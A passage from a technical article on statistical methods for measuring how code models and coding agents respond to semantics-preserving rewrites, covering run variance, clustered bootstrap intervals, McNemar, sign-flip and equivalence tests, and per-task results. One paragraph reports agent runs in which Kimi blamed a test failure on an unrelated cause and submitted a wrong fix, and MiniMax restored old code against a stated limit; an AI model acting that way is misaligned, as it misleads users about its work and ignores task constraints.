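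Agents' scores on hard tasks, however, can vary noticeably between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran each model in two agent frameworks, the programs that give a model tools and carry out its commands. Each combination had ten full runs at temperature 0 and ten at the temperature recommended for the model, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation in accuracy.

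One of their examples shows how a one-word difference can lead to a different outcome. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

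Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the evaluator is measuring. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same framework. Unless people will use the model at temperature 0, the share of correct answers it loses after a rewrite at that setting may be a poor estimate of the share it would lose in use.

Aditi doesn't report any reruns of unchanged inputs, so the IFs of 9.7% to 27.0% can't be compared with a rerun flip rate. That rate was probably low, because both models ran locally on one computer with greedy decoding. But even a rate of zero wouldn't show that the original answers would survive a trivial edit. If two tokens were nearly tied, almost any edit could have changed which one the model chose, even an extra blank line. To find out whether renaming loses more correct answers than a trivial edit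 does, an evaluator could include a trivial edit as a control and compare the losses.

### How many runs to do

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many benchmark runs an evaluator needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two systems. With the typical variation they observed, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine full runs of each system, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Detecting a two-point drop between one agent's scores on 500 original tasks and on their rewritten variants would therefore take 9,000 attempts. Many rewrites change scores by about this much, so a single run of each version will often be uninformative.

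The effect of a rewrite is much harder to measure on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. An evaluator who runs one task three times in its original form and three times after a rewrite should expect similar trouble telling which form the model handles better.

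Run-to-run variation differs among recent models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, repeated its full evaluation three times for several closed models. Scores have a maximum of 1, and their standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a gap this large suggests that evaluators shouldn't use one model's run-to-run variation as an estimate for another's.

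The order of the runs matters too. As Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out, the company hosting a model can change its software, load or routing at any time. If all the originals run on Monday and all the variants on Friday, such a change will look like an effect of the rewrite. Alternating originals and variants avoids this.

### *A Jagged Frontier*: 20 runs of each version

Mahmud and colleagues designed their study of repository rewrites around this problem. They took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues. They tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets, each in two agent frameworks, for a total of 16 configurations. The mini-SWE-agent framework gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can delegate parts of the work to other agents.

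In every configuration, the agent attempted each original 20 times and each of 20 random variants once, always at temperature 1.0. That comes to over 17,000 attempts. The main measure is the drop in the success rate:

$$\Delta = \text{share of original runs solved} - \text{share of variant runs solved}.$$

The study chose tasks partly because Opus 4.5 had solved them. For SWE-bench Verified it used issues that Opus 4.5 had solved on the public leaderboard, and for SWE-bench Pro it ran Opus 4.5 and kept the issues it solved. It then ran all the originals 20 more times, so lucky successes during selection don't bias the comparison. Using those successes as the baseline would have made the drop look too large. The selection still limits how far the results generalise. The study contains no tasks that Opus 4.5 failed during selection, so it would miss a rewrite that made such tasks easier.

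### More variants or more runs of each

An evaluator limited to 20 variant runs per task could run 20 variants once each or, say, four variants five times each. Mahmud and colleagues show that running 20 variants once each gives a more precise average.

Let *p*<sub>V</sub> be the chance that the agent solves a random variant *V*. Two things make the results vary. Some variants are harder than others, which the variance of *p*<sub>V</sub> measures:

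$$\sigma^2 = \text{Var}(p_V).$$

The agent can also succeed or fail by chance on any one variant. A single run on *V* has variance *p*<sub>V</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>), and the average of this over variants is

$$\nu = \mathbb{E}[p_V(1-p_V)].$$

With *K* runs on one variant, the success rate on it has variance σ² + ν/*K*, since repeated runs average out the agent's luck but not the difficulty of the variant. Averaging over *N* independent variants divides this by *N*. If the total number of runs is *R* = *NK*, then

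$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu}{K}\right) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R},$$

where μ̂ is the estimated average success rate. For a fixed *R*, the variance grows with *K* whenever variants differ in difficulty. With *R* = 20, σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.15, the two designs compare like this:

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, one run each (*K* = 1) | (0.04 + 0.15)/20 = 0.0095 | 9.7 points |
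| 4 variants, five runs each (*K* = 5) | (0.20 + 0.15)/20 = 0.0175 | 13.2 points |

The second design would need 40 runs to be at least as precise as the first is with 20.

Running each variant once measures only the average success rate and can't separate σ² from ν. An agent that solves three quarters of the variants every time and never solves the rest would produce the same kind of data as an agent that solves every variant three quarters of the time. A developer could look for specific weaknesses in the first agent, while the second is just unreliable. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to run at least some variants more than once. For the same reason, one failed run on a variant is weak evidence that the variant is hard.

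Even with 20 runs of each version, the measured drop for a single task is imprecise. In the example, if the agent solves the original 85% of the time, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about 25 points. Averaging over 28 similar tasks brings the margin below five points.

### What the repeated runs showed

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the 95% interval excluded zero in six. If no rewrite had any effect, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance, so six of 16 is good evidence that some of the drops are real. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. In the other three configurations, the rate rose by less than a point. These intervals account for variation between runs on the chosen tasks but not for the choice of tasks, which the next section covers.

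The ranking of models by robustness changed with the framework. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models, and 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. Opus had the largest drop of all in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, but the smallest of the four models in OpenCode on the same tasks. A model chosen for its robustness in one framework may therefore be less robust in another. Some of the smaller changes in rank are probably noise, since ten of the 16 intervals include zero.

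Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler framework is more robust. These are the averages over the four models:

| Framework | Originals solved, Verified | Drop, Verified | Originals solved, Pro | Drop, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 89.05% | 1.34 points | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 points | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

The evidence that scores drop more in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent is stronger on SWE-bench Pro, where this was true of every model except Opus. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger average drop in OpenCode comes entirely from Qwen. Without Qwen, the average drop would be about 1.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.7 in OpenCode.

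Three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, and on one of them its success rate fell by 50 points. The average Δ is a net figure, like the accuracy change, so large gains on some tasks can hide drops on others. After the rewrites, MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better on a task from the plotting library seaborn. Its average drop on SWE-bench Verified was 0.5 points, but without that task it would have been about 2.6.

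It's also hard to say which tasks are fragile. There are 432 results, one for each task in each configuration, and only 14 have intervals that exclude zero. With exact 95% intervals, one would expect about 22 by chance, although intervals for small samples are often wider than necessary. The overall pattern of 144 drops and 79 rises is more convincing than any single result.

The rewrites also made successful runs more expensive. Mahmud and colleagues excluded failed runs so that long failures couldn't inflate the figures. On SWE-bench Verified, costs rose in all eight configurations, from 4.0% for Opus in mini-SWE-agent to 22.9% for MiniMax in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, they rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. The number of steps rose by less, at most 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so agents were mostly spending more on each step. Some of this may come from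 reading longer files, since many of the rewrites add code.

The researchers also read the records of 20 runs, which they picked mainly because something unusual had happened in them. In one, Kimi attributed a unit test failure to a string that a rewrite had harmlessly split in two. It then treated the failure as unrelated to its own changes and submitted an incorrect fix. In another, MiniMax restored the old code despite the limit on decoys. The researchers still counted this as a run on a variant, which makes the measured drop smaller than it would otherwise be.

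## Confidence intervals and tests when outcomes share a program

Repeated runs show how much a result depends on the model's randomness, but the result also depends on which programs the evaluator chose. Aditi's 295 assertions come from only 40 circuit descriptions, so the study has much less independent data than its item count suggests. Assertions from one program share its signal names and nested conditions, and the model writes all of them in a single response. If it misreads an early condition, it will probably get several later assertions wrong too. If the response exceeds the 1,536-token limit, every assertion after the cutoff is missing.

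A group of outcomes that depend on one another in this way is a *cluster*. An evaluator who treats all 295 assertions as independent will usually get intervals that are too narrow and will too often find effects that don't exist.

### How much 295 assertions are worth

Suppose every program has *m* items, each with variance *s*², and any two items in the same program have correlation ρ. The sum of a program's items then has variance *ms*² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*s*², while independent items would give *ms*². The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

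$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Aditi's programs have 7.4 assertions each on average, which gives these values:

| Correlation within a program (ρ) | Design effect | Independent items that 295 assertions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 295 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 180 |
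| 0.3 | 2.9 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 70 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 40 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought this correction from the social sciences to language model evaluation. It describes the correction as a sliding scale between the top and bottom rows. The paper's examples include reading tests with several questions about one passage.

Collecting more assertions from the same programs does little to narrow confidence intervals. With 40 programs and ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of assertions per program would give only as much precision as about 133 independent assertions (40/0.3). Adding programs is a better way to narrow the intervals.

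### The clustered bootstrap

The design effect formula assumes programs of equal size and a simple average. IF is more awkward because its denominator, the number of items right on the original, also changes with the choice of programs. The *clustered bootstrap* handles both problems:

1. List the programs. Keep each program's items and variants together, with the verdicts on both versions.
2. Draw as many programs as the study has, at random and with replacement. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
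3. Pool all the items of the drawn programs, counting a program's items again each time it comes up. Recompute the numerator and the denominator, then divide.
4. Repeat this many times. Aditi used 10,000 redraws.
5. Sort the resulting rates. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The spread of the rates imitates how much the result would have changed if the evaluator had picked other programs of the same kind.

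Here is a small example with four programs:

| Program | Right on the original | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

The IF is 4/16, or 25%. One redraw might contain programs 1, 1, 3 and 4, which have 15 right originals and no losses, so its IF is 0%. Another might contain programs 1, 2, 2 and 3, with 17 right originals and eight losses, for an IF of 47%. Since there are only 256 possible redraws, we can calculate the interval exactly, as 0% to 63%. Treating the 16 items as independent gives 4% to 46%, but this ignores that all four losses came from one program.

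In Python, the procedure is:

```python
import random

def clustered_interval(programs, redraws=10_000, seed=0):
    # programs: one list per program of (before, after) verdicts,
    # with one pair for every item and variant
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    rates = []
    for _ in range(redraws):
        drawn = rng.choices(programs, k=len(programs))
        pairs = [pair for program in drawn for pair in program]
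        B = sum(before for before, after in pairs)
        L = sum(before and not after for before, after in pairs)
        if B:
            rates.append(L / B)
    rates.sort()
    n = len(rates)
    return rates[int(0.025 * n)], rates[int(0.975 * n)]
```

The function skips redraws that contain no correctly answered originals, because their IF is undefined. If this happens often, there is too little data for an interval.

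There is also a formula for a quick check. If program *c* has *B*<sub>c</sub> right originals and *L*<sub>c</sub> losses, the standard error of IF is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(L_c - \text{IF}\cdot B_c\right)^2}.$$

For the four programs, the formula gives a standard error of 20 points, compared with 11 for independent items. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate would extend below zero, which is impossible for a share, so the formula is better suited to larger studies.

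### The intervals for the SystemVerilog study

These are Aditi's clustered 95% intervals. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows what the interval for IF would be if the items were independent.

| Model and rewrite | Accuracy change, points | Any-flip rate | IF | IF interval, clustered | IF interval, independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reordering | −2.9 (−10.4 to +2.9) | 10.7% (4.7–18.4) | 9.7% | 2.6–19.3% | 5.6–13.8% |
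| Qwen, renaming | −1.0 (−7.3 to +5.2) | 13.2% (8.3–18.5) | 10.2% | 4.7–16.6% | 6.1–14.3% |
| Qwen, parentheses | −11.2 (−21.3 to −2.2) | 19.3% (10.7–28.9) | 21.8% | 10.5–34.1% | 16.2–27.5% |
| DeepSeek, reordering | +5.0 (−5.2 to +15.6) | 22.1% (14.9–30.3) | 16.1% | 8.4–24.5% | 10.2–22.0% |
| DeepSeek, renaming | +9.8 (−2.5 to +21.6) | 30.8% (23.0–38.9) | 19.5% | 8.8–30.6% | 13.3–25.7% |
| DeepSeek, parentheses | −4.1 (−13.7 to +6.1) | 25.1% (17.7–32.8) | 27.0% | 17.1–36.9% | 20.1–33.9% |

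For DeepSeek under renaming, the clustered interval for IF is 1.8 times as wide as the naive one, which implies a design effect of about 3.1. The 159 originals that the model answered correctly therefore provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. Across the six rows, the implied design effect for IF ranges from 1.9 to 4.4.

The design effect also depends on which rate is being estimated. In the same DeepSeek result, it is about 2.3 for the any-flip rate and 3.7 for the accuracy change. This is probably because items in one program tend to move in the same direction, which inflates the variance of the accuracy change (gains minus losses) more than that of the any-flip rate (gains plus losses). An evaluator should therefore calculate a separate design effect for each rate.

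None of the six IF intervals includes zero, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because IF can't be negative and a single loss makes it positive. With 40 programs, the lower end of the interval will be above zero whenever at least four programs contain a loss. Aditi sensibly presents the intervals as descriptions of uncertainty, not as significance tests. It is better to compare IF with its value on a rerun of the unchanged input than with zero.

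### Testing whether accuracy changed

The usual test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes is *McNemar's test*, which ignores items that didn't change and compares gains with losses. If the rewrite had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For DeepSeek under renaming, with 60 gains and 31 losses, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - L}{\sqrt{G + L}} = \frac{60 - 31}{\sqrt{91}} = 3.04,$$

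which gives a *p*-value of about 0.002. A chance result this lopsided would be very unusual, so the renaming appears to have raised accuracy. Yet the clustered interval for the accuracy change runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points, which includes zero.

They disagree because McNemar's test treats the 91 flips as independent. If whole programs had flipped together, the 91 flips would amount to only about 12 programs, eight improving and four getting worse, and a split like that could easily arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.39). The true dependence is probably somewhere between these two extremes, and the width of the clustered interval suggests a *p*-value of around 0.11.

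A *cluster sign-flip test* gives a proper *p*-value. The evaluator first subtracts losses from gains within each program. If the rewrite has no effect, the labels "original" and "variant" are interchangeable within each program, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The evaluator then computes the total difference for every combination of signs, or for a large random sample of them. The *p*-value is the share of these combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. The test requires the counts for each program, which Aditi's paper doesn't list.

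Two recent studies report both tests, though neither is about rewrites. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave coding agents 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with planted defects, and ran each agent five times on each pull request. In one comparison, a small model with help from a commercial checker removed the defects in 25 runs where a large model working alone did not, and the reverse happened in 11. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.029, but the sign-flip test over pull requests gives 0.27. Wynter treats the more cautious sign-flip test as the main one, although this works against the author's interest because Wynter's company makes the checker.

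Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often AI auditors catch faulty programs. One comparison used 110 faulty programs for 56 problems, at most two per problem. Accounting for clustering by problem raised the *p*-value from 0.0000004 to 0.00002, which makes no practical difference. This adjustment matters most when clusters are large and outcomes within them are strongly correlated.

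Testing several rewrites also raises the chance of a false alarm. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 26%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this by adjusting the *p*-values of all the comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report. In Aditi's study, only Qwen's 11.2-point fall with added parentheses has an interval that excludes zero. Judging by the interval's width, the *p*-value is about 0.02, and a standard correction for six tests would raise it to about 0.13. The fall is therefore fairly weak evidence of lower accuracy, even though the model lost 45 correct answers.

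### Few programs and rare losses

The clustered bootstrap works poorly when only a few programs changed. If all the changes go in the same direction, every redraw gives a rate on the same side of zero or exactly at zero. The interval can never cross zero, however weak the evidence. With 40 programs, the two methods compare like this:

| Programs that changed, all in the same direction | Does the 95% bootstrap interval exclude zero? | Sign-flip *p*-value |
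|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.25 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.125 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.063 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.031 |

With four programs, the bootstrap suggests a clear effect if all four change in the same direction, but four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight. Dong had this problem when testing whether clearer specifications help an auditor diagnose faults. All the changes went one way and the interval for the improvement was 7.7 to 51.4 points, but the exact test gave *p* = 0.0625. The exact test is safer to rely on with so few programs.

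If there are no losses, every bootstrap redraw gives an IF of zero, so the interval is a single point. Wynter had a case like this, in which one model repaired the defects in all 125 runs. The bootstrap interval was 100% to 100%, which gives no information about how the model would do on new pull requests. A Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares near 0% or 100%, gives 97% to 100% if the runs are independent. If we count each of the 25 pull requests only once, the lower limit is about 87%.

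For rewrites, the evaluator can instead put an upper bound on the share of programs that contain a loss. If that share is *q*, the chance that 40 randomly chosen programs contain no losses is (1 − *q*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 7%. A study of 40 programs with no losses is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with losses in up to about 7% of programs.

Confidence intervals can be unreliable when losses are rare, even if a few occur. Dong simulated data with 56 clusters and a known true rate, then checked how often the 95% interval contained it. Coverage was close to 95% at the rates of the study's main results, but only about 80% at a true rate of 3%. Dong warns that intervals for rates below roughly 10% may be too narrow. Two of Aditi's six IFs are at about that level, and they come from fewer clusters. The simulation assumed a particular correlation within clusters,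 so its numbers won't apply exactly to other data.

The same study rejected two other kinds of interval for paired differences because in simulation they contained the true value only 42% and 7.5% of the time. An evaluator can run a simulation like this without calling a model, by generating fake programs with a known IF, running the planned analysis on them a few hundred times and counting how often the interval contains the true value.

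No resampling method works well with very few clusters. A bootstrap of four programs resamples only four results, and if they happen to be similar, the interval will be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model for small evaluations. It simulated questions grouped into tasks, each with its own success rate that varied around an overall rate. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that included this grouping gave reliable intervals. However, the evaluator must choose a prior, an assumption about plausible rates made before seeing the data, and with four or five clusters that choice can affect the result considerably.

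### Choosing the cluster

The cluster should be the largest group whose items share something that could make them succeed or fail together. For Aditi, the cluster is the circuit description. If an evaluator takes 20 functions from each of ten repositories, the functions in a repository share its conventions and libraries, so the repository is the safer choice even though it leaves only ten clusters. An item's variants and repeated runs belong in the same cluster as the item.

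Near-duplicate programs can form hidden clusters. Ten programs made from one template by changing the names and numbers behave more like one program than ten. Aditi avoided this by choosing programs with unique structural templates.

An evaluator who isn't sure which unit to cluster by can compute both intervals. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Proves You Wrong* when they ranked four models on research proposals. They had 1,200 comparisons between pairs of proposals, six for each of 200 groups of papers. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking unchanged. The design effect formula gives a correlation within a group of about 0.05 to 0.12, much lower than in Aditi's data.

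Sometimes there are too few of the right clusters to resample. Dong tested auditors on 280 data files made from only four scientific datasets, so Dong resampled the files within each dataset and stated that the intervals left out variation between datasets. The results therefore apply only to those four datasets.

### Comparing two models

Two models usually run on the same programs, so their rates should be compared on the same redraws. In each redraw, the evaluator computes both models' IFs and subtracts one from the other. The percentiles of these differences give the confidence interval. If some programs are hard for both models, drawing them raises both IFs, so the difference varies less than it would with separate redraws.

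Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for computing an interval for their difference. Under renaming, the intervals for Qwen (4.7–16.6%) and DeepSeek (8.8–30.6%) overlap, and their IFs differ by 9.3 points. If the errors in the two estimates were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +22 points. If their correlation were above about 0.5, the interval would exclude zero. The correlation can't be determined from the published intervals. The evaluator should also limit the comparison to items that both models got right on the original, and apply that limit within each redraw.

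A formula can replace the bootstrap for comparing accuracies. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes the difference between two models' scores on each question, computes the standard error of the average difference, and adds a term for the correlation within clusters. It also covers *mixed-effects models*, which can compare more than two code models at once by giving each cluster its own random shift. The simple version of a mixed-effects model assumes that items are equally correlated in every cluster. This is only approximately true if some programs have nearly interchangeable items and others don't, so comparing the result with the clustered formula is a good check.

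### New programs or new runs

Resampling programs shows how results might vary with other programs of the same kind. In their study of coding agents, Mahmud and colleagues instead kept the tasks fixed and resampled only the runs, so their intervals show how much the average drop could change if the same agents attempted the same tasks again.

For each task and version, they redrew the number of solved runs out of 20 from a binomial distribution with the observed success rate, and repeated this 20,000 times. This method has the same weakness at the extremes as the clustered bootstrap. If an agent solved a task in all 20 runs, every redraw gives 20 out of 20, as if the agent could never fail. Agents solved most of the original tasks most of the time, so some intervals are probably slightly too narrow.

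The choice between the two methods can matter a lot. In the configuration with the largest drop, three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. Redrawing the runs always keeps those three tasks, while redrawing the tasks would sometimes leave them out and sometimes include them twice. Even if the other 23 tasks all had equal drops, the margin of error when generalizing to new tasks would be nearly five points either way.

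Treating tasks as fixed is reasonable for deciding whether a rewrite affected an agent on a given benchmark. A claim about how agents handle rewritten code in general needs a confidence interval that accounts for variation across tasks, and tasks chosen to represent that code. Resampling tasks also captures some run-to-run variation, because every observed result contains it. But as Dong points out, resampling can't show how much the numbers would change with a fresh set of runs on the same tasks; measuring that requires repeated runs.

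### Showing that a rewrite makes no difference

An interval that includes zero isn't enough to show that a rewrite leaves accuracy unchanged, because the interval from a small study will include zero almost regardless of the size of the true change. The interval for DeepSeek under renaming includes zero, but it also includes a rise of 20 points.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an *equivalence test* starts by assuming that the change is large enough to matter. The evaluator first declares a margin *m*, the largest change that would be unimportant. The standard version then runs two one-sided tests, one against a rise of *m* or more and one against a fall of *m* or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the accuracy change lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

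Singh works out how many items this takes. For each item, the change in correctness is −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. If losses and gains are equally common, the variance of this number is simply the any-flip rate, *p*<sub>d</sub>. The required number of items is then

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

Here 1.645 sets the 5% significance level, and 0.842 is meant to give the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true change is zero. DeepSeek's any-flip rate under renaming was 30.8%, so a margin of two percentage points would require about 4,770 independent items.

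That is actually too few. The test fails if either of its two parts fails, so the 20% risk of failure has to be split between them, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282. With the published formula the power is only about 60%. The corrected requirement for DeepSeek is about 6,600 items. These are corrected figures for other flip rates and margins:

| Any-flip rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
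|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 170 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 690 |
| 30.8% | 26,420 | 6,600 | 1,060 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items required. The figures also assume that the true change in accuracy is zero. If it is one point, a two-point margin leaves only one point of room, and the requirement nearly triples, to about 19,000 items for DeepSeek. The increase is less than fourfold because only one of the two tests is then likely to fail, so the value 0.842 applies again.

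All these figures also assume independent items. The design effect for DeepSeek's accuracy change was 3.7, so 6,600 independent items are equivalent to about 24,600 assertions, or 3,300 programs like Aditi's, compared with the 40 programs in the study.

Evaluators shouldn't use Singh's flip rates to plan a study of rewrites, because those rates come from compressed models. Half of the 1,707 comparisons had a flip rate below 12%, well below DeepSeek's rate under renaming. Evaluators can estimate a flip rate from a small pilot instead. Singh's results still show that a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to the number of items needed. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a typical flip rate of 4.8%, compared with 14.0% for the broader and easier MMLU, so MMLU needs almost three times as many items.

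Most of the comparisons Singh collected were too small to be conclusive. The older group has 1,398 comparisons from a public leaderboard, mostly of models from 2023, and the newer group has 309 comparisons published by a single vendor.

| Result | Older group | Newer group |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within two points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

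The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a detectable difference can still be smaller than two points. Neither group is a random sample of compressed models, so the percentages describe only the public record. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks.

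Singh's controlled experiment compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods need sample text for calibration, and Singh repeated each comparison with five random samples. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Many rewrites also involve random choices, such as the new names in a renaming, so an evaluator who compares two kinds of rewrite using one random draw of each could easily get a ranking that another draw would reverse.

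Equal accuracy also doesn't show that correct answers survive. To show that, the evaluator should set the highest acceptable IF in advance and check that the upper end of the clustered interval is below it. If Aditi had set that limit at 20%, Qwen would have passed under reordering and renaming, with upper ends of 19.3% and 16.6%, and failed under added parentheses.

For planning, the number of right originals needed to estimate IF to within ±*w* is roughly

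$$B = \frac{1.96^2 \times \text{IF}(1 - \text{IF})}{w^2} \times \text{design effect}.$$

With an IF of 20%, a five-point margin of error and a design effect of 3, a study would need about 740 correctly answered assertions. DeepSeek got about four assertions right per program, so a study like Aditi's would need roughly 185 programs.

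## Measured results by coding task

Published loss rates range from about 1%, for GPT-5.4 judging refactorings, to more than half, for small models that classify C++ programs. Differences between the models explain only part of that range, because the studies also use different tasks and rewrites and count different things. Some papers report only the model's accuracy on the original inputs and its accuracy on the rewrites. If the model got nearly every original right, these two accuracies determine IF to within about a percentage point. Otherwise, they can be consistent with almost any IF.

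### Writing formal specifications

In FormalBench, Le-Cong and colleagues ask a model to annotate a Java method with statements that a verifier can prove. For example, if a method adds 2 to `num` on each of `t` passes through a loop, the model could state that the result equals `num + 2*t`. The model usually also has to write loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass. One wrong invariant can make the whole specification fail.

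To test robustness, they kept the half of their rewrites that an automatic metric rated most natural, and only programs with at least three rewrites. That left 1,794 variants, which they gave to three models:

| Model | Originals verified | Variants verified | IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% |

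No model's success rate fell by as much as two points, but each model failed on more than a quarter of the programs it had originally gotten right. New successes on other programs offset most of these failures. If we treat the two sets as matched, Claude newly failed on about 3.9 of every 100 programs and newly succeeded on about 2.2.

These rates are less certain than one might expect from 1,794 variants. Each program has at least three variants, so there are at most 598 programs. Claude succeeded on only a tenth of them, so its IF comes from at most about 60 programs. If each program's variants either all passed or all failed, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points either way, as large as the gap between Claude and DeepSeek.

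Some of the losses are probably ordinary run-to-run variation, since the models ran at temperature 0.7 and the flip rate doesn't correct for it. For example, Claude's 10% success rate could mean that it can specify one program in seven and succeeds on each of those 70% of the time. Rerunning the original programs, without any rewrites, would then give an IF of 30%.

The verifier could also cause losses. It has to prove each specification against the rewritten program, and a proof that works for a `for` loop may fail for the equivalent `while` loop, even if the specification is still true. An evaluator could measure this by copying each accepted specification onto the variant, adjusting any names, and running the verifier again. If a specification fails this check, the failure is due to the verifier, not the model.

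### Judging refactorings

Gheyi and colleagues ran each of their two main models five times on the unchanged inputs, which lets them separate the effect of a rewrite from variation between runs. The model sees a Java program before and after a faulty refactoring and must say whether the new version fails to compile or behaves differently. If it reports a change in behaviour, it must also write a test that exposes it, and the scorer runs that test on both programs.

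The robustness test made one harmless addition to the pre-refactoring program in each of the 226 cases: a comment, or an unused field, import, local variable, inner class or separate class. Accuracy barely changed, going from 93.8% to 94.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.5% to 80.1% for GPT-OSS-20B.

The paper doesn't give losses and gains, but a reader can work them out from its accuracies and its lists of cases that each model got wrong both times. The figures for repeated runs give the same counts for a second run of the unchanged inputs:

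| Model | Compared with the first run | Losses | Gains | IF | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Second run, same inputs | 2 | 4 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Variants | 3 | 4 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Second run, same inputs | 23 | 12 | 12.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Variants | 23 | 22 | 12.6% | 19.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B lost 23 of its 182 correct answers after the rewrites, and it also lost 23 when rerun on the original inputs. Without that rerun, its IF of 12.6% would have looked like a moderate weakness. The match is partly luck, because the rerun, the second of five runs, was the weakest, and the other reruns would probably give a slightly lower baseline. Even so, there is little sign that the rewrites did any harm.

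For GPT-5.4, three losses out of 212 are compatible with a true IF of up to about 4%. The rewrites were also mild, since they only added code or comments, so Gheyi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these rewrites. The rewrites changed only the program from before the refactoring, so the two versions now differ in one more way, such as an unused field that appears only in the first. This extra difference is small and doesn't seem to have distracted either model much.

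### Predicting what a program returns

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. The model is given a function and an input and has to produce the exact output.

They made two kinds of variant. For the first, they swapped operands, swapped the branches of `if` statements, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or inserted dead code. For the second, they replaced every identifier with a name drawn from 50 large Python projects, with common names more likely to be chosen, so the new names were familiar but unrelated to what the function does. They ran each variant on the original input to check that the output was the same.

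The paper reports accuracies, not losses. The limits derived earlier from *B* and *T* still apply, and for the strongest models they are very tight. The lowest and highest possible numbers of losses can never differ by more than *N* − *B*, the number of originals the model got wrong, so the range for IF is at most

$$\frac{N-B}{B}$$

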